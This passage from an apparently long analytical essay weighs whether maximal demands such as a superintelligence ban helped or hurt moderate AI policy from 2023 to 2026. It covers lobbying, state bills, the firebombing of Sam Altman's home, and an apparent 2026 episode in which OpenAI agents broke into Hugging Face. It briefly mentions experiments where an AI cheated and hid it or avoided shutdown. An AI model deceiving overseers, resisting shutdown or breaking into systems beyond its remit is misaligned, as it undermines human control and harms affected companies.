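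Some advocates give a cautious answer because they believe it. They think the current race is reckless but fear that a badly designed halt would make things worse. One of them compared the call to stop with left-wing Iranians' confidence that the Shah's regime had to go. Those Iranians were right about the Shah but did not get the government they wanted.

### Has anyone told the politicians?

Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's strategy, thinks the argument about respectability is premature because most politicians have not heard the case. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says persuading lawmakers is the easiest step, because they do not want to die either. He finds it harder to get their attention, explain the danger and find something each of them can do about it. ControlAI sends cold emails and then briefs politicians in person.

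Experts had told ControlAI that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window. In just over a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on AI extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

A sceptical reader counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons on the list. The others on the list sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. On 3 February, 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion on the dangers of chatbots, which suggested to the reader that signatures on AI are not hard to get. The reader then looked up five of the MPs and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence.

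Another reader divided political actions into "fake and real". The reader argued that information may be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that legislators must believe in the danger to pass a law that stops companies from earning a great deal of money. Alfour answered that this was easy to say in hindsight, when the statements existed and the laws did not. He wants a series of public steps of increasing difficulty, which is fairly close to Levin's ratchet.

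Alfour's case looked stronger by September 2026, when Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the Commons and dozens of other politicians supported it. But AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer, and nobody knows how many of those politicians would have backed the bill without those break-ins.

The 112 lawmakers signed a statement that combined an alarming belief, that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", with a fairly moderate demand, that the government keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. Much of the evidence that Soares and Alfour offer is of this kind. It suggests that politicians will listen to a frightening account of AI, which Levin did not dispute, but it is much weaker evidence that they will tolerate a demand for a halt.

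Alfour also has a moral objection. He thinks that people who work in AI policy and fear extinction should say so, whether or not it helps. *Saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should first ask whether a policy would achieve its goal and whether anyone could implement it, and only then discuss politics. It adds that anyone who calls a policy politically impossible should have a record of getting such predictions right. Few people in AI policy have such a record, though few have a record of correctly predicting success either.

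### Sincere and tactical demands

Soares and Alfour ask for what they want. A tactical demand is one that somebody makes for its effect on other people's opinions, without wanting it or without caring whether it makes sense. Advocates can be tactical by asking for either more or less than they want.

One essay, written for effective altruists by someone who had heard senior members of the movement discuss shifting the window on AI risk, argues against trying to do so. It accepts that the window fairly describes how people are penalised more for expressing some opinions than others, but considers it a mistake to use the window for prediction. To move the window on purpose, an advocate would have to know who will hear a claim, how reporters will change it, how opponents will respond to it and how everyone else will react to the opponents. Even the direct effects of a claim are hard to foresee,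 and the effects of other people's reactions are much harder.

People think they can shift the Overton window because they remember the times it seemed to work. Anyone can write a tidy history of how same-sex marriage became acceptable, but "nobody writes the postmortem on the strategic frame that vanished without effect." The essay's example is AI. For years, many effective altruists feared extinction but talked about global catastrophes and technical problems to build credibility first. Then AI improved suddenly, the public became interested almost overnight, and scientists outside the movement began to discuss extinction without any of that preparation. The window shifted without help from the movement, which had moved its own public position away from its beliefs.

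The essay admits that its own history is also oversimplified. The patient work probably won some credibility, and effective altruists were never united about extinction. It also allows an exception for strategy with a well-defined audience, a short chain of causes and quick feedback, as in a legal campaign. Lobbying a few committee members over one reporting rule seems to qualify. So the argument is strong against anyone who demands a ban in order to make audits popular, but it hardly applies to Levin.

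Matthew Yglesias reaches a similar conclusion about demands that go too far. In Slow Boring, he suspects that activists like the "mutant" version of the window partly because it saves them from arguing with their friends. A campaigner for a $15 minimum wage may not want to tell a fellow campaigner that $50 is a bad idea, so she tells herself that he is moving the window. Yglesias suggests that she ask whether extremists on the other side have ever made their moderates look reasonable to her. Donald Trump's flirtation with extreme racists convinced Yglesias that the administration was full of racists, rather than warming him to Trump's limits on immigration, and American support for immigration rose to a record high.

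That is a good test of assimilation, but it is slightly unfair to the tactic because Yglesias was never going to support Trump, and contrast can sway only people already close to switching.

Yglesias thinks that activists have confused advocacy with bargaining. Legislators negotiate over an ambitious housing bill because they accept that building more homes is a good idea, and those who think the idea is stupid don't negotiate. He therefore wants donors to fund people who argue carefully for things they believe. By his test, a superintelligence ban is a legitimate demand if its supporters can answer obvious questions, such as which training runs it would forbid. MIRI has tried to answer such questions in its draft treaty.

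It is often hard to tell whether a demand is strategic or sincere. Some people who said "defund the police" were deliberately stretching the window, while others thought that asking for mild reform would misrepresent how unjust they found policing. One reader of the essay pointed out that people tend to see a demand as honest if they agree with it and as manipulative if they don't. Small demands can raise the same suspicion. ControlAI once ran a campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and a critic of Alfour's post guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had been misleading.

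It is hard to find anyone in AI safety who publicly asks for a ban but privately wants only audits. The documented cases of insincerity are the people Leahy and Gabe describe, who ask for audits but want a halt. A hostile legislator trying to show that audits are the first step towards shutting AI down would find better evidence in these people's private opinions than in MIRI's published ones.

### Does asking for a pause do damage?

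Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that people who fear catastrophe should oppose the campaign for a pause. In September 2025, he had already advised against building a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He returned to the subject in spring 2026, after Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres.

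Leicht warns in *Press Play To Continue* that campaigners could win the wrong kind of pause. To pass one, they would need the support of everybody who dislikes AI, including people worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies. Most of these groups have bigger lobbies than the people who fear extinction, so the coalition would drop safety provisions first when it settled the details. An international treaty would take years, and politicians would want something to campaign on before the presidential primaries, so they would pass a domestic pause first and promise to deal with the rest of the world later.

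Investment, chips and engineers would then move to countries that had not paused. Leicht thinks this would waste today's lucky situation, in which several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the supply chain, and shortages of computing power limit how quickly AI can improve. An industry that regrew after a pause might be harder for voters to influence. On this argument, a partial pause would be worse than no pause, even though partial success is better than nothing in most campaigns.

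In *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a supporter of a pause replies that its purpose is to buy time to make AI safe, and that who leads the race matters little if it ends in extinction. The reply also argues that Leicht assumes the politics will stay much as they are, even though AI is gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue. It adds that America's national security establishment would oppose a pause that bound only America, so the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. In the reply's view, Leicht's fears come true only if people worried about extinction have "precisely enough power to mess things up" and no more.

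Leicht answered in the comments that this happens quite easily, because helping to make a pause popular takes much less influence than making a coalition hold out for a treaty. He thought the prediction about the national security establishment was far too specific, since it required the establishment to be strong enough to delay a popular bill for months or years but not interested in killing it. He accepted that he had not properly explained why a pause would mean starting again.

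Later events partly support each of them. The later Sanders and Casar bill still reflects concern about extinction, since it would ban superintelligence, but its pause does not depend on other countries agreeing to anything similar.

Leicht also thinks that radical flank effects will not occur here, because they need moderates who share the radicals' broad aims and he could not find any. Within hours of the data centre bill's appearance, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea, using words such as "idiocy". A moderate who did borrow from the campaign would probably take its popular worries about jobs and leave out extinction.

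His article also contains an argument for the opposite conclusion. He predicts that legislators will condemn the pause as an easy way to show that their own AI bills are not hostile to technology. If such a bill requires audits, audit campaigners would benefit from the contrast, as in the popular version of the Overton window, though pause campaigners would hate it. And moderate counterparts did appear within a few months, at least outside Congress, when employees of the AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier".

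Leicht wants advocates to start with disclosure and whistleblower protections, then build a market for independent audits, and then use what the auditors learn to design narrower rules. The supporter of a pause asked what happens if the auditors find that a system is too dangerous. Someone who expects that finding has no reason to wait for the audits. Leicht replies that nobody knows enough yet about how AI will develop to justify anything as drastic as a pause. This disagreement is again about AI rather than campaigning.

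The LessWrong post *Don't associate AI safety with activism* objects instead to PauseAI's style. It argues that PauseAI makes the public trust AI safety arguments less because it looks like groups that care more about their cause than the truth, even though it does not behave like them. The post offers no data, as one reader noted. Schürmann's German results suggest the opposite for ordinary demonstrations, which are mainly what PauseAI organises.

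Having no popular movement may also do harm. After a violent attack in 2026, which PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence might be a foreseeable result of alarming people before building a broad coalition that could turn their anger into politics. It is doubtful that such a coalition could hold together, since Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little in common among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence.

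### Two teams

Many advocates would rather not choose between moderate and maximal demands. They want some groups to ask for a halt and others to ask for audits, with each making the other's work easier. Levin allowed that an ideal movement might contain both. A PauseAI volunteer has described a "pincer movement" in which radicals prepare an audience for moderates, but said he campaigned for a pause because he wanted one. Da Rui and Fournes, both PauseAI members, would leave shifting the Overton window to more radical groups. The most likely candidate is Stop AI, which Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls the most radical, so the arrangement would include Stop AI's civil disobedience even if the other groups objected.

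*Overton window shift amnesia*, by Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, explains why radicals might shift the Overton window and get no credit. Elmore remembers that almost none of the adults around her supported gay marriage in 2000. She thinks people forget their old opinions once the window has shifted, and that this forgetting makes the shift permanent. She is right about the shift, but supporters of gay marriage asked for what they wanted and eventually got it, rather than asking for something larger to make it look modest.

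In practice, moderates and radicals have trouble trusting each other. Effective altruists used to assure one campaigner that the moderates knew what they were doing, privately supported strong regulation, and would say so when the time was right. The campaigner later decided that this had probably been wrong, or at least oversold. Moderates worry that being associated with radicals will hurt them. One moderate, who was glad that PauseAI existed, pointed out that if a group says it wants a pause but will negotiate, opponents quote only the first half.

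Disclosing a strategy can undermine it, depending on the strategy. If a group asking for audits admits that it secretly wants a ban and is leaving others to demand one publicly, a lobbyist can read the admission out in committee, and any criticism the group has made of the ban will look staged. Distancing would then be worth little, since respondents in the Austrian experiment would probably not have believed in a distance that both sides had agreed on. One outside commentator has recommended such a scheme, with loud activists in the streets and respectable people in Senate offices making small requests designed to sabotage AI. Anyone who did this would give opponents their best argument against every audit bill.

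A group that opposes a ban can say so, and so can a group that wants one. Either can mention in passing that the other may be useful to it, as the PauseAI volunteer did, because an opponent who quotes the remark learns only that the two groups disagree. But some moderates don't oppose a ban. They could say publicly that they would support one and that audits are worth having in the meantime, which is the kind of honesty Soares recommends, though they would then lose the distance from the ban's advocates that was supposed to help them.

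## Did maximal demands help or hurt moderate AI policy, 2023 to 2026?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on radical flank effects in AI policy, so the evidence is the record of what governments and companies did after campaigners asked for a pause or a ban. The order of events is not enough to establish that a maximal demand influenced a decision. It also matters whether the decision-makers mentioned the demand, and whether something else would probably have led them to the same decision. Nearly all of the record concerns radical demands. The exception is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, a violent tactic that needs separate treatment.

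### From the pause letter to the executive order

On 30 March 2023, while the Future of Life Institute's pause letter was in the news, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way (White House, 2023). The reporter then read out Yudkowsky's claim in TIME that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". People laughed. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre called the claim "pretty dramatic" and went back to describing the comprehensive process.

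Both demands came up in the White House press room within days. Jean-Pierre gave the same answer to both, and only the more extreme one drew laughter. Her answer is a reason to doubt that either demand changed much, because she was describing work that had begun before them.

Moderates did well over the next seven months. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Two weeks later, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured licensing for the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of that month. In October, President Biden signed the executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs.

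Akash, the advocate who had asked policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, thought the pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and even the TIME article had helped shift the Overton window for the better. Levin was unsure whether the pause letter had helped. He thought that the Future of Life Institute, as the radical group, and several less radical groups had probably all influenced the EU's AI Act. He did not know which strategy deserved credit for the executive order, though he thought most people would call its contents minor requests compared with licensing or a pause. Both men were judging from outside the government.

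Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, came closer to giving direct evidence. He told the witnesses that he wanted safeguards but would worry about a complete stop, because the rest of the world would not pause. A few months later he and Senator Hawley proposed licensing. He might have taken this position because the pause letter let him present safeguards as the milder option, or he might have wanted safeguards all along and mentioned a pause only because it came up.

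ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and GPT-4 in the same month as the pause letter, and senators would probably have held hearings on such products without any letter. Altman's support for licensing is also hard to credit to the letter, since OpenAI had already raised the idea of independent review "at some point". The letter may have influenced what the hearings covered more than whether they took place. Without it, senators might have spent more time on copyright and fake news and less on loss of control.

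The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, but two months later they signed the extinction statement. The statement asked nothing of them, and people who are training large models were never likely to sign a call to stop. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the letter made a bare warning look easier to sign, as the popular version of the theory would suggest.

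### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky's TIME article asked for much more than the letter he had refused to sign. He wanted an international agreement to shut down all large computer clusters and cap training compute, with the cap falling over the years and no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

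This was a radical demand about how states should enforce a treaty, and MIRI's 2025 draft agreement also allows military force as a last resort. Readers could easily mistake the demand for a radical tactic. Vice ran a headline describing an AI theorist as preferring nuclear war to advanced AI, and explained in the story that he wanted people to fear AI more than the chance that his own proposals would start such a war.

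In 2024 Levin reported that he regularly heard "bombing datacenters" used as an example of a clearly extreme policy. Sometimes this may have made a less radical idea seem more reasonable. Sometimes people used it as evidence that the "doomers" wanted to do crazy things and did not deserve a hearing, and often as evidence that people in AI safety were socially clumsy or did not understand politics.

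That is the best evidence on how the TIME article was later used, and it suggests that the same sentence led to both contrast and assimilation. It comes from one man, who already thought such demands did more harm than good and gave no examples of bills that suffered. Still, he had no reason to mention times when the sentence seemed to help unless he had noticed some.

The article also won people over, in the way Lehman describes. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI until he came across the article, according to Transformer. He now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public.

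The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. The centre said such statements did not reflect its values. It had never asked for a ban, yet it had to disown someone who had been drawn in by the field's most extreme article. But the trouble came from his talk of arson, which is separate from asking for a ban.

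### A big bill, then a smaller one

SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to write the moderates' demands into American law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in California in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster, but the bill did not pause development or require licenses.

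Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, as did many investors and some prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. Some venture capitalists claimed that it could send start-up founders to prison. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention a pause in his explanation.

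The people who fought over the bill don't blame the maximal demands either. Soares and the drafter who quarrelled with him both blamed the bill's contents. Soares also suspected that the bill had made Newsom and Pelosi less willing to do much. Lobbying seems enough to explain the veto. The companies had money and access, the bill would have cost them something, and the governor of California has reasons to keep the technology industry happy.

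Opponents attacked the bill's sponsors for their fears of extinction, which many of them dismissed as science fiction. That is assimilation of a sort, but it tied the sponsors to a belief about AI, not to a demand for a halt. The Center for AI Safety had warned of extinction without making that demand. If opponents found the belief itself ridiculous, the centre would have gained very little by repeatedly condemning the pause letter, since it would still have believed that AI might kill everyone.

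After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill. Wiener then wrote SB 53, a disclosure law that also protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the first bill's compulsory audits and the power to sue over disasters. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed the first bill.

This looks more like a door-in-the-face sequence than anything the ban's supporters have done. The same senator went back to the same governor with a smaller request, and the governor, who had refused the first one, agreed. A year is a long gap compared with those in the experiments, and Newsom may have agreed because the experts persuaded him or because the second bill put a lighter burden on companies, rather than because he felt he owed Wiener a concession. But the first bill probably helped the second, because it made frontier AI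 a subject that the governor had to have a policy on.

SB 1047 is weaker evidence about the effects of demanding a ban, because it was a moderate bill. Its history shows that asking for audits can lead to a law on disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois has since enacted its own law. States copy one another, so Hochul's willingness to sign owes more to SB 53 than to anyone's demand for a halt. When the sponsors of the three laws issued a joint statement in September 2026, the warning shot they described was AI agents breaking into companies.

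### "Doomers"

In October 2025, a few weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He has also spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". According to Fortune (2025), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, used a similar phrase, "AI safety industrial complex", and accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California.

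That same week Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's subpoenas to non-profits, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), Sacks and Kwon alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes.

These men used the language of doom against a disclosure law and its supporters. Critics of maximal demands fear that moderates will be linked to extremists in this way. The Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence can't have provoked the three men, because the institute published it on 22 October, after they had all spoken, but the earlier pause letter might have. However, Sacks complained that safety rules would favour Anthropic over smaller competitors, a complaint that doesn't really apply to people who want to close the whole industry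 down.

Krishnan also gave a partisan explanation, arguing that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. Party politics explains much of what happened in Washington after January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order along with many other things Biden had signed. But it doesn't explain why Trump officials, according to an Axios report cited by Platformer, pressed legislators from his own party in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills setting safety and transparency requirements for AI companies. Those bills were mild by the standards of AI legislation.

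The hostility extended beyond the United States, and beyond rules to concern about safety itself. France dropped the word "safety" from the name of the AI summit it hosted in February 2025. Its lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, called the earlier attention to catastrophic risks "a bit of a science fiction moment". Vice President Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Both thought the danger was exaggerated and were not arguing against a pause, so a movement that had only ever asked for audits would have met the same objection.

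Campaign spending offers similar evidence. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. An affiliate ran an advertisement attacking him over work that Palantir, his former employer, had done for the immigration agency ICE. The advertisement did not call him a "doomer", which suggests that the insult is not effective with voters. Perhaps its makers had seen the polls in which most voters are worried about AI themselves.

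The AI industry seems to have organised against moderate demands directly. Some advocates expect a different order, in which a demand for a ban makes companies build a lobby that they later use against audits. But investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025, after two years of fighting over state bills and two months before the superintelligence statement. Nobody can say whether the industry would have raised as much money without the pause letter.

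### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 25 July, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the hack "has blown the Overton Window right open". One reader agreed, saying it was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another said people on Reddit thought anyone who believed the story had fallen for AI marketing, but that some politicians had noticed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act.

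Leong credited the breach, and he feared that the opening would not last, because the one after ChatGPT had not. That earlier opening closed even though demands for a pause continued in 2024.

More happened in the next five months than in the previous two years.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees of the AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
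| 8 September | Alex Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules in the United States |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects guardrails for AI |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
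| 1 December | Downing Street announces its four guardrails |

Amodei's essay is striking because in 2023 he and Altman declined to sign a request for a six-month pause. In the essay, he asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, and he committed Anthropic to the first unilaterally. ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

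Supporters of maximal demands may be right that this shows the window moving. It would be the kind of persuasion Overton had in mind, since slowing down became acceptable in itself. There is also some support for the popular version of his idea, in which extreme demands make lesser ones seem moderate. Amodei and the employees both wrote of "pacing" the frontier, a word that sounds mild only to someone who has heard of a pause. A company can use it to endorse going more slowly without conceding that it should ever stop.

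However, none of the executives seems to have credited the people who had asked for a pause. Amodei argued from what the systems can now do, writing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, was "starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI had more immediate reasons to want national rules. It was answering for the breach, Senator Hawley had opened an investigation into it that week, and a single federal law would spare it from dealing with each state separately.

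One of Soares's readers thought the Overton window in Washington had shifted "almost entirely" because AI had improved. Soares partly agreed, but replied that congressional staff had been receptive when he started meeting them in the summer of 2023. He added that the official at his dinner had worried about superintelligence in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with a cheap and capable model. He also thought that experiments in which an AI cheated and hid it, or avoided being shut down, had persuaded people at least as much as new capabilities had. He suspected that blunt advocates had caused more of the shift than cautious ones, though he called this a guess.

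The two explanations are hard to separate because they work together. Some effective altruists had argued before the breach that slow coalition-building would never be enough, and that advocates should have plans ready for a sudden shock, most likely an AI disaster. If so, a maximal demand is useful because it is available when politicians suddenly want one. The Sanders and Casar bill, which includes PauseAI's old compute threshold, looks like an example. This mechanism is closer to Milton Friedman's advice to keep alternatives alive than to a radical flank effect, and it helps the ban more than it helps audits.

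Trump's rejection of guardrails is hard for either side to use as evidence. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He said this within days of Amodei's essay, so he was rejecting a chief executive's request as much as any campaigner's, and his usual reason for opposing rules has been competition with China. Years of talk about extinction may have led him to see any guardrail as a way to slow AI, as a critic of maximal demands could argue, but his officials had opposed transparency bills for reasons unrelated to a halt.

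Two weeks later the president signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The Associated Press described the arrangement as the companies policing themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. Moderates had asked for compulsory audits. They got only voluntary ones, but from a president who had just dismissed the idea. The contrast with a ban may have helped the moderates. But two of the companies had already offered to let outside evaluators in, so the president was mostly agreeing to what they planned to do anyway.

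Of the events in the table, the British ones come closest to the sequence the popular version predicts. Campaigners asked for a ban, the government refused, and twelve weeks later it proposed reporting duties and independent checks. If a minister ever admits that the bill made those measures easier to win support for, this will be the best case in the record. For now there are other explanations. Before it came to power in 2024, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Sobel's own committee had asked for compulsory transparency, and Burnham gave much the same reason as Amodei, that AI might soon improve itself.

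### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco and started a small fire. Authorities allege that less than an hour later he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he was carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. California charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, and federal prosecutors added explosives and firearm charges.

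He pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). His public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that the state had overcharged "a property crime, at best". Within two days police arrested two more people over a shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. Transformer reported that they had no known connection with the first man.

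The suspect had a thin connection with AI safety groups. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act", according to Fortune (2026). According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), its moderators warned him about an ambiguous message, and he never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

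Blame for the attempted firebombing followed within the weekend. "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," Krishnan wrote on X, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

*From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, went further and described "the AI doomers" as a group that had begun attacking offices and chief executives, although there was only one suspect. This is a clear case of assimilation, because the label covers everyone who thinks AI might cause extinction, including people who only want incident reports.

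Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, was more careful. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Angelo (2026) quotes him saying that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He put the doomers at one extreme and people who promise everyone a beach house at the other. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all of AI's critics as doomers. Wolfe's impression of the remarks changed after he read them in full.

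Others directed the blame back at the industry. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. After the attack he wrote that fear of AI was justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". NonZero Newsletter argued that writers are not morally responsible when their words inspire people to do things the writers never encouraged, but that if anyone assigned blame anyway, some should go to the self-serving libertarianism of Silicon Valley.

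The safety groups all quickly distanced themselves from the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's president called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the day it happened (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi wrote that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but conceded that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme acts, and he wanted advocates to work constantly to prevent that.

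Distancing itself from violence was hardest for Stop AI. The group said that its current leaders were committed to non-violence and that it had removed its co-founders the year before over "provocative statements regarding violence". In November 2025 OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that a man with past ties to Stop AI had threatened OpenAI staff.

PauseAI's demand for a pause puts it on the radical flank in most policy debates, but compared with a firebomb attack it looked moderate. It also argued as a moderate group would, saying that frightened people need a peaceful way to act and that without organised movements they would be left alone with nobody to urge restraint.

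Doug McAdam, a Stanford University sociologist who studies social movements, expected the attack on Sam Altman to help moderates. He told Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that it was "not unusual" for a movement like this one to produce a radical flank, and that radical outbursts can give its moderate wing more credibility. He thought the movement as a whole was gaining visibility and leverage even while people condemned its fringe. But he spoke in the week of the attack, so he was making a prediction based on other movements, and the historical record on violence is mixed at best.

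Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, worried instead that more attacks would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. The visible harm began at once. Holly Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebomb.

The attack's effect on public support is unclear. Proposals to ban superintelligence polled about equally well in February 2026, before the 10 April attack, and in September, after it. A large backlash ought to show up in these polls, but the pollsters and questions differed. The Hugging Face breach also came between the attack and the September poll, so the attack could have lowered support for a ban by several points before the breach raised it again. Nobody seems to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the attack.

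Some people approved of the attack. Angelo describes comments on Instagram and TikTok that cheered the attacker on, and Duffy found one user on X who called him a hero and several who called the attack "justified". These people were probably angrier about jobs and billionaires than about extinction. Three days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed a data centre, and left a note about data centres at his door. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. These incidents can be explained without safety groups' demands.

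The attack may have had a slower effect on what companies are willing to say. Ellis and colleagues report that the threats have led technology executives to reconsider how they talk about their products to a wary public, and Lehane's answer to the backlash was to explain better why AI will be good for people. Much of the moderates' case rests on chief executives publicly admitting that their products could be catastrophic, and executives who are afraid have a new reason to stop admitting it.
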